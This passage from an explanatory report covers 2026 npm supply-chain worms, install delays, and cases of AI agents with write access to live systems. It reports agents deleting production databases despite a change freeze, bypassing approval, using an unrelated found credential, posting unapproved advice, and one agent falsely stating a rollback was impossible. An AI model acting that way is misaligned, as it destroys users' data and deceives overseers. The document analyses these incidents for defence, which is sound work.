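| About 21:00 | They finish checking all 295 packages and start to mark the bad versions |
| 21:30 | They have found the cause and cleared the caches |

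The attacker published 84 versions of 42 packages to npm in about six minutes, roughly half of them in a single second. By then, the malicious files had been in the cache for nearly eight hours. Anyone who checked the proposed change that afternoon would have found it closed and empty.

The release build skipped its normal publishing step because its tests failed, but the malicious code published the packages anyway, using the temporary credential that npm makes available to the build. TanStack's review lists the lack of required human approval for each release among the weaknesses to fix, since any code running in such a build can publish.

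The infected TanStack packages carried valid certificates of origin, which record the build system that produced a package. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, calls the worm the first documented npm worm to produce them. The certificates were accurate, because TanStack's own system had built the packages. A certificate would be just as valid for a package that an AI agent had broken by mistake.

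#### Detection and removal

TanStack had no alarm on its own releases and learned of the attack from outsiders. It wrote in its review that this took about 20 minutes, but it also gave the time of the public report as about 19:50, which is 24 minutes after the second set of versions was published and 29 minutes after the first. It also named two different people as the discoverer. One is Ashish Kurmi of the security company StepSecurity, who attributes the detection to the company's automated package analyser. The analyser may well have flagged the attack before 19:50, so 29 minutes is best read as the time to a public report.

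The attack was also unusually easy to notice. Linsley notes that an attacker whose code did not break the tests might have gone undetected for hours longer.

The maintainers acted before they knew the cause. At 20:10 they revoked one another's permission to change the code, in case somebody's computer had been compromised. That guess was wrong, but the precaution had little downside. SafeDep's early outside analysis, *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026), also misidentified the cause and inferred that the attacker had stolen GitHub credentials.

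Removing the packages took longest. Under the rule npm introduced after left-pad, the maintainers could withdraw almost none of them, because other packages depended on them. They could only *deprecate* the bad versions, which adds a warning but does not prevent installation, and wait for npm to delete the files. Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* says that the maintainers deprecated the versions "within the hour" and that npm removed the files later that evening. By TanStack's own timeline, deprecation started about 70 minutes after the public report and 100 minutes after the first bad version was published.

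| | Axios | TanStack |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to publish | 39 min for 2 versions | 6 min for 84 versions |
| First known run on an outside machine | 89 s | At most 80 s |
| First automatic flag | 16 min before release, on the dependency | No exact time |
| First public report | About 40 min to 2 h | About 29 min |
| Removal by npm | About 2 h 50 min to 3 h 30 min | Later that evening |

All times below the first row count from the first bad release of the package itself.

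After the attack, TanStack removed the unsafe test builds and pinned the outside tools its builds use to exact versions, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). TanStack also tightened control over publishing and acknowledged that it needed its own monitoring.

#### The spread to other publishers

The malicious code was a version of a worm that researchers call Mini Shai-Hulud. By the end of the day, Unit 42 had documented 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages. SafeDep counted slightly more, about 400 versions of over 170 packages, all published within five hours. The counts probably differ because the companies stopped counting at different times. The attackers also published malicious versions of two packages on PyPI, and SafeDep could not tell where they got the credentials.

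The worm grew from 42 packages to 169, doubling twice at an average of once every two and a half hours, compared with every 26 to 37 minutes for Code Red. This worm's average is a little misleading because it grew in jumps. By SafeDep's count, 137 of the packages belonged to four publishers, including 65 from the automation company UiPath. One useful credential could add dozens of packages at once, followed by a lull until the worm found another.

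Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* (2026) reported on 12 May that the worm seemed to be slowing but could not explain why. That evening somebody published the worm's source code. GitHub soon removed the code, but others had already copied it. On 1 June an attacker used a variant to infect at least 32 packages from the software company Red Hat.

### The wave of 19 May

Eight days after the TanStack attack, the same worm family appeared in charting packages from Alibaba's AntV project. The attackers had taken over a single npm account, atool, and used it to publish the infected packages directly.

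Reports differ on the size and duration of the Mini Shai-Hulud attack on npm packages. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026) counted 631 versions of 314 packages in 22 minutes. The security company Snyk gives 637 versions of 323 packages between 01:39 and 02:06 UTC. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits Hundreds of npm Packages in AntV Ecosystem* cites Socket's figures of 639 versions of 323 packages, starting at about 01:56 and lasting roughly an hour. Unit 42 gives the same totals as Socket and a similar duration.

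Snyk's account is the most useful because it divides the wave into two bursts. The first, of about 317 versions, ran from 01:39 to 01:56, and the second, of about 314, began at 02:05 and lasted about a minute. They add up to SafeDep's total of 631, so the two companies were evidently counting nearly the same thing. Socket's starting time matches the end of the first burst and may be when its analysts began to see the packages. The best estimate is therefore 27 minutes from the first version to the last. The counts differ by only 8 versions and 9 packages, too few to matter in practice.

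The account had permission to publish 547 packages. Reviewing the 631 versions at one a minute would have taken a person more than ten hours. A limit on how many packages one account may publish in ten minutes could have stopped most of these releases, though it would also have inconvenienced projects like TanStack that normally release dozens of packages together.

### ChainDrop

On 4 August 2026 another variant of the worm, ChainDrop, spread from the maintainer of keyv, a package for storing data. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* reports that keyv alone had over 600 million downloads in the previous month.

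The size of the outbreak is less certain than that of the May waves. Microsoft counted more than 400 infected packages. StepSecurity listed 444 packages and 2,212 versions, according to BTW Media. The Belgian company Aikido found at least 868 packages but only about 1,380 versions, according to CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages*.

StepSecurity counted about five versions per package and Aikido fewer than two. The later count also isn't higher in both columns, as it would be if both companies had counted one growing list at different times, so they must have used different methods or seen different parts of the outbreak. "More than 400 packages" is a safe minimum, but the published totals don't show whether the real number was twice that.

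ChainDrop was also hard to cut off from its operators. It sent stolen data to an address it looked up in a public record on the Ethereum blockchain, which the operators could change without touching the infected machines. On 4 August they switched to an address they had registered less than an hour earlier, so companies that had blocked only the old one were no longer protected. Unit 42 saw traffic to the new address from four continents within about 19 hours.

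### Downloads and infections

News reports usually give the size of these attacks in downloads. Axios, for instance, has over 100 million downloads a week, or about 1.8 million every three hours, but that counts every version, and most of those downloads would have been of harmless ones. If 1% had been of the newest version, there would have been about 18,000 bad installs. Nobody has published the real percentage.

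Unit 42 estimates that the packages affected by the TanStack attack had 520 million cumulative downloads "in the affected window". That figure is too large to be the number of malicious copies installed that evening, because Unit 42 gives the most popular affected package 12.7 million downloads a week, and it would need about 41 weeks to reach 520 million. TanStack said it did not know how many people had downloaded the bad versions, and the number was still unclear when heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026) covered the attack.

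Counting downloads of a bad version would not show how many machines it infected. A build server may download the same version hundreds of times a day, each time on a temporary machine. A private mirror may download it once and pass it to a thousand computers.

Some installed copies also fail to work. The attackers behind the May worm misnamed a file in at least one version of Mistral AI's JavaScript package, and SafeDep found that its install script failed as a result. Datadog Security Labs found that the Linux program installed through axios crashed in containers, the isolated environments that many build servers use, after sending the attackers a list of files. The attackers received some data from those containers but gained no lasting control, so whether to count them as infected depends on which of the two one wants to measure.

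Direct observations give much smaller numbers. Huntress saw at least 135 of its customers' machines contact the axios attackers' server. Unit 42 detected ChainDrop running in 10 separate environments, although the infected packages had hundreds of millions of downloads a week. These are minimums, because each company sees only its own customers. Unit 42 also found 453 public repositories that matched the worm's method of storing stolen data, but these belonged to only five accounts, so 453 is not a count of victims.

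The useful measure of oversight is the number of machines that ran the bad version before each stage of the response. One such count comes from a security test in which Claude published a package that 15 systems ran. There is no count as good for the large npm attacks.

### What removal leaves behind

After npm deletes a version, a private mirror that has already saved it can keep supplying it until the mirror's owner deletes it too. In May, SafeDep obtained one of the malicious Python packages from a mirror that PyPI's block had not yet reached. SafeDep wanted the copy for research, but an automatic build could have fetched it just as easily.

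Copies also remain in build caches and in the standard disk images from which companies start new machines. Microsoft advised ChainDrop's victims to clear the caches and rebuild those images, because otherwise every later build could contain the worm. Searching for the malicious files is not always enough, because the axios attackers' install script deleted itself and put a clean description file in its place, so the folder looked normal.

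The worms of 2026 also copied themselves into software projects. They added settings that restarted the worm when a developer opened the project in the editor VS Code or began a session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A colleague who downloaded the project could therefore be infected without installing the npm package. In the ChainDrop sample that Unit 42 studied, a mistake meant that only the VS Code route worked.

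Stolen credentials cause the longest delays, because deleting the package does not revoke them. In an example from Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the malicious code ran on the monitoring company's build machines at 19:21 on 11 May, within 80 seconds of the first TanStack release. Grafana Labs replaced the credentials it thought the worm had taken, but missed one.

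| Time since the code ran | Event at Grafana Labs |
|---|---|
| 60 hours | An attacker first uses the missed credential |
| 66 hours | The attacker starts copying the company's code |
| 4 days 2 hours | The attacker demands a ransom |
| 4 days 13 hours | The security team learns of the demand |
| 5 days | The company disables all credentials it knows to be affected |
| 6 days 4 hours | It finishes replacing the others that might have been exposed |

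The attacker copied all of Grafana Labs' code repositories, including private ones. The company refused to pay and found no sign that anyone had altered its code or reached customers' live systems. The packages had been off npm for more than two days when the attacker first used the credential. Removing them sooner would have helped Grafana Labs only if npm had acted within the first 80 seconds.

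Replacing credentials could also be dangerous if done in the wrong order. Unit 42 found that the May worm installed a program that checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub credential still worked, and deleted the user's files if the owner had cancelled it. The program shut itself down after 24 hours. Until then, responders had to find and remove it before they could safely cancel the credential, which the attackers could keep using in the meantime.

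## Delaying package installation, 2025–2026

An *install delay*, or dependency cooldown, is a rule against installing package versions younger than a set age. If npm takes three hours to remove a bad version, a company with a one-day delay never installs it, even though the delay doesn't make the registry respond any faster.

Delaying package installation began as a way to avoid broken builds. Renovate, a program that proposes package updates, offered a delay in 2019 because npm let authors withdraw a release within 72 hours, according to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026). In 2025, security became the main reason for the delay.

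### The evidence for waiting

In November 2025 the software engineer William Woodruff argued in a blog post that everyone should use install delays, which he called "empirically effective" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Attackers may prepare for weeks or months, but once they start to exploit a package, somebody usually stops them within hours or days. Of the ten attacks Woodruff counted, including the one on chalk, eight lasted less than a week, and a 14-day delay would have stopped all but one. The exception was presumably xz, a compression tool whose hidden back door went unnoticed for about five weeks.

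Ten well-known attacks are a small sample. Two later counts are larger, but they disagree.

| Count | What it covers | Stopped by a 7-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Woodruff, 2025 | 10 attacks | 8 |
| Santos-Grueiro, 2026 | 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks | 40 |
| daniakash, 2026 | 21 widely reported incidents | 11 |

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) included only attacks that used stolen credentials. The malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and a one-day delay would have stopped 36 of them. daniakash's blog post *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* also counted sabotage by maintainers, attacks on build systems and long infiltrations like event-stream, where a week's delay makes little difference. Delays therefore work well against sudden takeovers of popular packages but poorly against attackers who stay hidden for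 months. All three counts are somewhat too favourable to delays because they leave out malicious versions that nobody has found.

Tassio (2026) used detection times from GitHub's security advisory database to recommend an 8-day delay, close to the week that most people already suggested.

The attack on LiteLLM, a Python package for calling AI models, shows how many users install new versions immediately. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to the first report at 1 hour 19 minutes, and PyPI blocked the package 1 hour 12 minutes later. In that time the malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installs were fetching the newest version. This share is $p$ in the pull formula.

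### How a minimum age works

With a delay set, an installer chooses a version in four steps:

1. It fetches the list of versions and their publication times.
2. It drops those outside the range the project accepts.
3. It drops those younger than the minimum age.
4. It installs the newest version left.

Many tools also apply the delay to indirect dependencies, according to *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026). Ruby's Bundler exempts versions already recorded in a lock file.

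A package's age must be measured from a date that the publisher cannot set. Composer, the package manager for PHP, used a date that could come from the publisher's own files, so an attacker could have made a new release look old. *Composer 2.11 Cooldown Policy* (Shocm, 2026) gives this as the reason Composer postponed its installation delay feature until October 2026. Nesbitt found a similar gap in Dependabot, GitHub's update program. Dependabot measured the age of build steps shared on GitHub from the date of the underlying code, so a version written 100 days ago but released yesterday would pass a seven-day check.

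Some delays also allow exceptions. By default, pnpm, an alternative to npm, waits until a version is one day old but will install a newer one if no older version fits. Recent versions of pnpm disable this fallback if the user sets the delay explicitly. Santos-Grueiro's figure of 36 out of 41 assumes a delay with no fallback.

### Changed defaults

Few projects turned on a delay while it was optional. Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot had adopted its delay within ten months of the option's release. Most chose seven days. In 2026, several tools changed their defaults. Robert took the dates for pnpm and npm from the registry.

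| Date | Tool | New default |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January 2025 | pnpm 10 | Packages' install scripts do not run |
| 28 April 2026 | pnpm 11 | One-day delay |
| 8 July 2026 | npm 12 | Packages' install scripts do not run |
| 14 July 2026 | Dependabot | Three-day delay for routine updates |
| 28 July 2026 | npm registry | Scan before anyone can install |

npm has offered a minimum age since February 2026, but leaves it off by default.

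GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that scripts from dependencies now run only if the project explicitly allows them. The restriction also covers a build step that npm used to run automatically whenever a package contained a certain file. According to Socket, attackers had already begun using that file to avoid scanners that checked only declared scripts. The new default would have blocked the axios attackers' installer but not the malicious code in chalk, which ran only when somebody used the finished program.

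npm's scan typically takes about five minutes, after which the registry releases the package, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). This is prior approval for every publication, and it protects users who have never heard of install delays. OpenSourceMalware's *npm prepublication malware scanning* points out that npm was already scanning every version and had only moved the scan ahead of release. A GitHub engineer had warned in April that even 1% of false alarms would disrupt hundreds of legitimate publishers a day, which limits how strict an automatic block can be. ChainDrop spread through npm a week after the July notice, so the scan either missed it or did not yet cover every release.

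GitHub also restricted what untrusted builds can write to a shared cache, which was the attackers' route into TanStack.

### Who finds the fault while others wait

Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who delay installation depend on others to install first and get hurt, and that if everyone waited, nobody would be left to raise the alarm.

This is only partly right, because scanners can detect a malicious package before anyone installs it. Socket flagged the package behind the axios attack before any axios user had received it. If every user waits a week, scanners still work just as fast, and the delay prevents harm outright.

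When faults are discovered through use, however, waiting can change who is harmed while hardly reducing the harm. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from users, and a developer found the event-stream code by chance. Suppose that somebody notices a fault only after 10,000 installs, and that a new version normally gets 20,000 a day. If nobody waits, discovery takes half a day. If 90% of users wait a week, the others take five days to reach 10,000 installs. In both cases, about 10,000 installs go wrong before discovery. If 95% wait, the others would need ten days, so those who waited start installing the faulty version before anyone has found the fault.

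Accidental faults mostly belong in this second group. If an AI agent publishes a version that miscalculates a tax, a malware scanner won't detect the error. A delay still helps if some users deliberately install the version first, ideally on test machines, as in a staged rollout. Debian, a version of Linux, has long worked this way. New packages go to a branch called "unstable" and usually wait 2 to 10 days before moving to the next branch.

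Attackers can also adapt. *On dependency cooldowns*, by the blogger insanitybit (2025), argues that past attacks prove little, since they took place when attackers could count on quick updates. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) expects patient attackers to write code that stays inactive until the delay ends. Scanners can still find such code by reading it, but only if they have a rule for the technique. The real maintainer also gets a week to notice a release they did not make. A worm would lose most of its speed, because each new generation would have to wait out the delay before infecting anyone who used a cooldown. insanitybit would rather restrict what packages can do during installation and make publishing credentials harder to steal. Those measures would help, and they can be combined with a delay.

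### Urgent security fixes

The most serious drawback of waiting is that it postpones fixes for known flaws, so most tools make exceptions. Dependabot opens security updates immediately, and Elixir's package manager lifts its delay when the installed version has a published security advisory. npm 12 warns the user when the minimum age blocks a fix.

An exception triggered by an advisory can come too late. *Open or Sneaky?* (2021) examined 3,655 advisories and found that 69% appeared after the fix, and the median lag for those was 25 days. During a seven-day delay, most such fixes would look like ordinary updates. insanitybit adds that an attacker could report a flaw in the old version to hurry people onto a malicious new one. Someone needs to verify that the release is a fix before exempting it.

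A simple model shows how much the exception matters. The yearly value of waiting $d$ days is

$$V(d) = \lambda L\,S(d) - (1-e)\,u\,a\,M\,d.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of malicious releases a company would install each year if it did not wait, $L$ is the loss from each, and $S(d)$ is the share of these releases that the registry removes within $d$ days. On the cost side, $u$ is the number of security fixes a year, $a$ is the daily chance of a break-in through each unrepaired flaw, $M$ is the loss from a break-in, and $e$ is the share of fixes exempt from the delay.

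Suppose the company would install one malicious release every ten years, needs ten security fixes a year, and faces a daily risk of 1 in 1,000 from each unrepaired flaw. Either kind of break-in costs $500,000. These numbers are invented, but $S(d)$ can come from Santos-Grueiro's data, which give 88% after one day and 98% after three. (The longest known removal time was 2.5 days, so waiting a week stops no more of these releases than waiting three days.)

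| Delay | No exceptions | Exempt if an advisory is already out (31%) | All security fixes exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $38,900 | $40,400 | $43,900 |
| 3 days | $33,800 | $38,400 | $48,800 |
| 7 days | $13,800 | $24,600 | $48,800 |

Without exemptions for fixes, each day of waiting costs $5,000 a year, and one day is the best of the three choices. If every fix is exempt, a longer wait costs nothing in this model, so three days or more is better. The middle column is probably too pessimistic, because attackers are less likely to know about a flaw before its advisory appears.

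The last column assumes that no malicious release passes as a security fix. If more than about a fifth of malicious releases did, the company would do better to wait one day and allow no exceptions.

The model leaves out the inconvenience of waiting, which seems modest. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a company-wide delay that blocked 71 downloads in its first twelve days. All the ones Jurković checked were normal releases. A week also adds little for companies that rarely update. Industry figures cited in *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) show that the median package in live services is already 278 days behind its latest major version.

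### Coding agents that choose packages

Coding agents now choose and install packages without a person checking the version. Sharma and colleagues measured which versions the agents choose by giving 60 programming tasks, three times each, to Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and to OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The tasks asked for a feature and never mentioned a package.

Among runs that used the expected package, Opus declared an outdated version in 29% and DeepSeek in 39%. The result depended mostly on how the agent added the package. For GitHub's shared build steps, which have no install command, both models wrote version numbers from memory and were out of date every time. On npm and PyPI neither was ever out of date, because the agents mostly used commands that fetch the newest release. (The npm result comes from only 17 runs.)

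Agents are exposed to known flaws when they rely on memory and to newly published malware when they use an install command. An install delay addresses only the malware.

Sharma and colleagues built YUL, a tool that checks each package an agent tries to add and blocks outdated versions. With YUL, 39 of 42 Opus runs and 52 of 54 DeepSeek runs that involved outdated packages ended on the latest release. But during an attack like the one on axios, the latest release is the malicious one, and YUL's rule would block the safe older version. A better rule would require the newest version that has passed the minimum age, with exceptions for verified fixes.

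The check needs to run outside the model. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) found that coding agents followed written installation instructions without questioning the package's name, source or version. The same models recognised the attacks when asked to look for them, and a program that checked packages before installation caught most of the remaining attacks. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) reports that it helped to add advice on delaying installation to the instructions that all the company's coding agents read. However, a model can ignore such advice. DeepSeek sometimes treated YUL's corrections as a possible attack, and once insisted that the current version of a package did not exist.

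An agent that can edit a project's settings can also switch off the delay. *Dependency cooldowns in rust* (ekse, 2026) shows that when Cargo, the package manager for Rust, refuses a version as too new, its error message includes the setting that overrides the refusal. An agent trying to finish its task may apply the override without considering, as a person might, whether it is wise. Jurković's company enforces its delay on a server between its machines and the public registries, so an agent has to wait unless it can change that server's settings or reach the registries another way.

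## Agents with write access to live systems, 2025–2026

Between July 2025 and April 2026, five errors involving AI agents and live systems drew wide attention. In three, an agent had more access than its task needed and issued a destructive command. In the other two, an agent gave wrong advice and a person acted on it.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a service whose agent builds and runs software from written requests. SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, had been using Replit to build an app for nine days when the agent deleted the app's live database. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, had ordered a freeze on all changes and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

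Only those instructions enforced the freeze. Replit used one database for testing and live data, so an agent that could edit test records could also delete real ones.

The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the recovery took a couple of hours. According to Fortune (2025), the agent also wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing. That explanation is poor evidence of the cause, since the agent was wrong about whether the data still existed.

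Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Within days the company began giving each app separate test and live databases and keeping the agent out of the live one by default. It also announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

### Kiro, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending. Four people familiar with the matter said that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" (Rosner-Uddin, 2026, *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*). The service was down for 13 hours in mainland China.

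Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, normally needs approval from two people before a change goes out. *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, an article from The Verge, explains that Kiro had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. These permissions let the agent bypass the approval rule.

Amazon blames the interruption on user error, not AI. It says a misconfigured role was the cause and the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and no customer asked about it.

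These accounts disagree mostly about whether to call Kiro's command or the overly broad permissions the cause. Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro issued the command, and The Verge agrees that the permissions were too broad. The accounts do contradict each other on the number of outages. Rosner-Uddin's report in the Financial Times described at least two involving AI tools, but Amazon says the second never happened.

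### Amazon's shop and Meta, March 2026

In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report about an internal document prepared for a meeting on the outages. An early version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but the reference was removed before the meeting.

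Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that none involved AI-written code. In the AI-related incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon adds that its systems let the engineer's mistake have a broader effect than it should have. It does not say whether this incident was the six-hour outage, so the outage cannot safely be attributed to an agent's advice.

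The same month, an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw the incident report. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, engineers could see company and user data they had no permission to view, Landymore writes in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

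Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent had only answered a question. The employee knew the answer came from a bot, and further checks would have prevented the exposure. All of this may be true, but it also means that an agent with permission only to post on a forum can cause a serious incident when an employee with more access follows its advice.

In both companies' accounts, a person could have stopped the agent's error before it reached the live system. Neither person had been assigned to review the agent's work, and each was trying to solve a problem when the agent offered a solution.

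### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. This is the nine-second deletion in Wang and colleagues' list of incidents. The hosting company, Railway, has confirmed the deletion.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes the sequence in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

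1. The agent was doing routine work in a test environment when a login failed.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database.
3. It searched for a credential and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created it to manage web addresses.
4. It sent Railway a single delete command, which applied to the live volume.

The credential gave access to everything in the account. Crane says Railway gave no warning of this and offered no narrower credentials. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower credentials did exist, but concedes that the easiest way to create a credential gave it too much access. Railway already held volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours in case the owner changed their mind, but it deleted them immediately when a program sent the command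 directly.

Crane alerted Railway within 10 minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Crane believed the backups had disappeared with the volume and restored a three-month-old copy. That Saturday, customers arrived at car rental companies that had no record of their bookings.

Railway later recovered everything. Abdelwahab explains that the command had made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and Railway also keeps separate copies for disasters. Railway's founder, Jake Cooper, said the recovery took about 30 minutes once engineers began, according to TechRound. So nearly all of the delay came between the alarm and the start of the repair. Railway now applies the 48-hour wait to every deletion, including the backups.

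### Which errors spread

| Case | Access that allowed it | Time to harm | Time noticed | Length of disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | One database for test and live data | Seconds, by the agent's account | No exact time | About 2 hours |
| Kiro | Operator's permissions, broader than intended | No exact time | No exact time | 13 hours |
| Amazon retail | An engineer's own access | No exact time | No exact time | Up to 6 hours |
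| Meta | Posting on a forum, then an employee's own access | No exact time | No exact time | Almost 2 hours |
| PocketOS | Credential for the whole account | 9 seconds | Within 10 minutes | Over 30 hours |

The deletions at Replit, AWS and PocketOS were fast, but each command destroyed one target, and no shared system copied the deletion to others. PocketOS's customers suffered because they depended on its database, not because the error reached their own machines.

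Meta's agent posted its mistake in a shared forum that many employees could read, but only one is known to have acted on it. Amazon's outdated wiki was also shared, and could have misled many people and agents. The engineer's change affected more of the website than it should have, which suggests that it spread, but Amazon has not explained how.

### The case for more review

Companies usually respond to such errors by having people check more of the work. After the Kiro outage, Amazon required a colleague's review for access to live systems. In March, Dave Treadwell, who runs the technology behind Amazon's online store, told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes, according to a Financial Times report described by Fortune (2026). Treadwell also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the store.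 NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that a 90-day "code safety reset" covered 335 critical systems and required two reviews and written documentation for each change.

Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. The reports of the 90-day reset are compatible with this denial if the two reviews applied to every change, AI-assisted or not. The report of senior approval specifically for AI-assisted changes is harder to reconcile with the denial.

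There are good reasons to require senior review. An experienced engineer may know that a wiki page is out of date when a newer colleague could not tell from reading it. A second person is also less invested in the agent's answer than someone who has just asked for help. Restricting the rule to critical systems limits the delays it causes, and an hour's wait for a routine change matters little compared with six hours without a checkout. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* recommends senior review for the same kinds of systems. The deletions at Replit, AWS and PocketOS are not evidence against review, because nobody had to approve the destructive commands before they ran.

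The difficulty is finding enough reviewers. Quinn (2026) objects in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Amazon has been laying off the people it would need. The company cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, though many of those cut were middle managers rather than engineers.

A second reviewer also helps less if both reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each catches 80% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of errors get past both. But if both consult the same outdated wiki, they may miss the same errors and let as many as 20% through.

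### Reviewing at an agent's pace

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, argues that working with agents makes people worse at overseeing them. It gives several reasons, drawing on research into automation, psychology and coding tools.

An agent produces plans, commands and results faster than a person can read them. It also asks for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve, which is known as *approval fatigue*. People tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, especially if they see it before forming their own view. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Experts also relied too heavily on agents when working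 slightly outside their field, for example in an unfamiliar programming language.

The longer-term problem is that operators get less practice as machines do more of the work, so they are less prepared when a machine fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983.

The paper reports no experiment of its own, and some of the research it cites concerns chatbots or essay writing rather than the approval of commands. It gives good reasons to expect review to get worse as volume rises but does not establish how much worse. In an analysis of 164,000 workers by the software company ActivTrak, time spent on focused, uninterrupted work fell 9% after they adopted AI tools, Roytburg reports. Careful review needs that kind of time, but the analysis covered AI use in general and did not test whether anyone missed more errors.

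A simple model shows why volume matters even if reviewers never tire. Suppose a reviewer has $T$ minutes a day and divides them equally among $n$ actions, a share $b$ of which are harmful. Suppose also that the chance of missing a harmful action falls exponentially with the time spent on it, with $\tau$ as the time constant. The average number missed each day is then

$$M = n\,b\,e^{-T/(n\tau)}.$$

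The table assumes four hours of review a day, one harmful action in 1,000, and $\tau$ of two minutes. All three numbers are invented.

| Actions a day | Time for each | Harmful actions caught | Average time between misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 minutes | 86% | 123 days |
| 120 | 2 minutes | 63% | 23 days |
| 600 | 24 seconds | 18% | 2 days |

Ten times as many actions lead to about 60 times as many missed errors, because there are more errors to find and less time to review each action. Keeping the review time at four minutes per action would take ten reviewers. Approval fatigue would make the results worse than the model predicts, since a reviewer who has approved 999 harmless actions has little reason to expect the next one to be different.

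Mitchell and colleagues propose interfaces that make people pause at important points, rotating reviewers, training to recognise fatigue, and regular practice of the underlying skills. These could improve each review, but they do not give reviewers more time. The other way to help is to give them fewer actions to approve, which is safe only if the unreviewed actions can be undone.

### What can be undone

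Whether an action can be reversed usually depends on what the operator set up beforehand. A deleted file is easy to restore if the system keeps old versions, but it is lost if no other copy exists. Vanlightly's *Remediation* lists techniques that databases have long used to make operations reversible, such as recording every operation before carrying it out, keeping old versions of data, and storing backups that nobody can alter.

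| Action | Can it be undone? | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a database | Yes, before the final deletion | A waiting period or a separate backup |
| Changing a setting | Usually, if the setting did no lasting damage | The previous version |
| Overwriting records | Easily at first, then with more difficulty | Old versions and a log of who used the new ones |
| Posting wrong advice | The post can be removed, but people may have acted on it | A record of who read it |
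| Revealing private data | No | A check before release |

Railway's 48-hour wait would have turned the PocketOS deletion into a short outage. It would not have helped at Meta, where restoring the right permissions stopped further access but nothing could undo the disclosure of any files engineers had already read.

### What a restore point needs

A *restore point* is a saved state to which a system can return. For an agent's project, it needs to include the database as well as the code. If the code goes back three days but the database does not, the old program may look for data that has since moved.

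Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes restore points that contain the files, installed packages, settings and database, and the agent's conversation and memory. Restoring the memory matters because an agent that remembers discarded work may act as though it existed, as the agents in AI Village did with their invented contact list.

By default, a rollback at Replit does not change the database. The user must choose to include the test database, and must restore the live one through a separate procedure. This is sensible because returning live data to an earlier time also erases every legitimate order or booking made since then. But a user in a hurry may restore only the code and believe that the data was restored too.

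Previewing an earlier version before restoring it reduces the risk. Neon, a database company that works with Replit, says it can create a separate branch of the database exactly as it was at a restore point. Replit loads the matching code and agent memory, so the user can try the old version without touching live data.

### When others have built on the error

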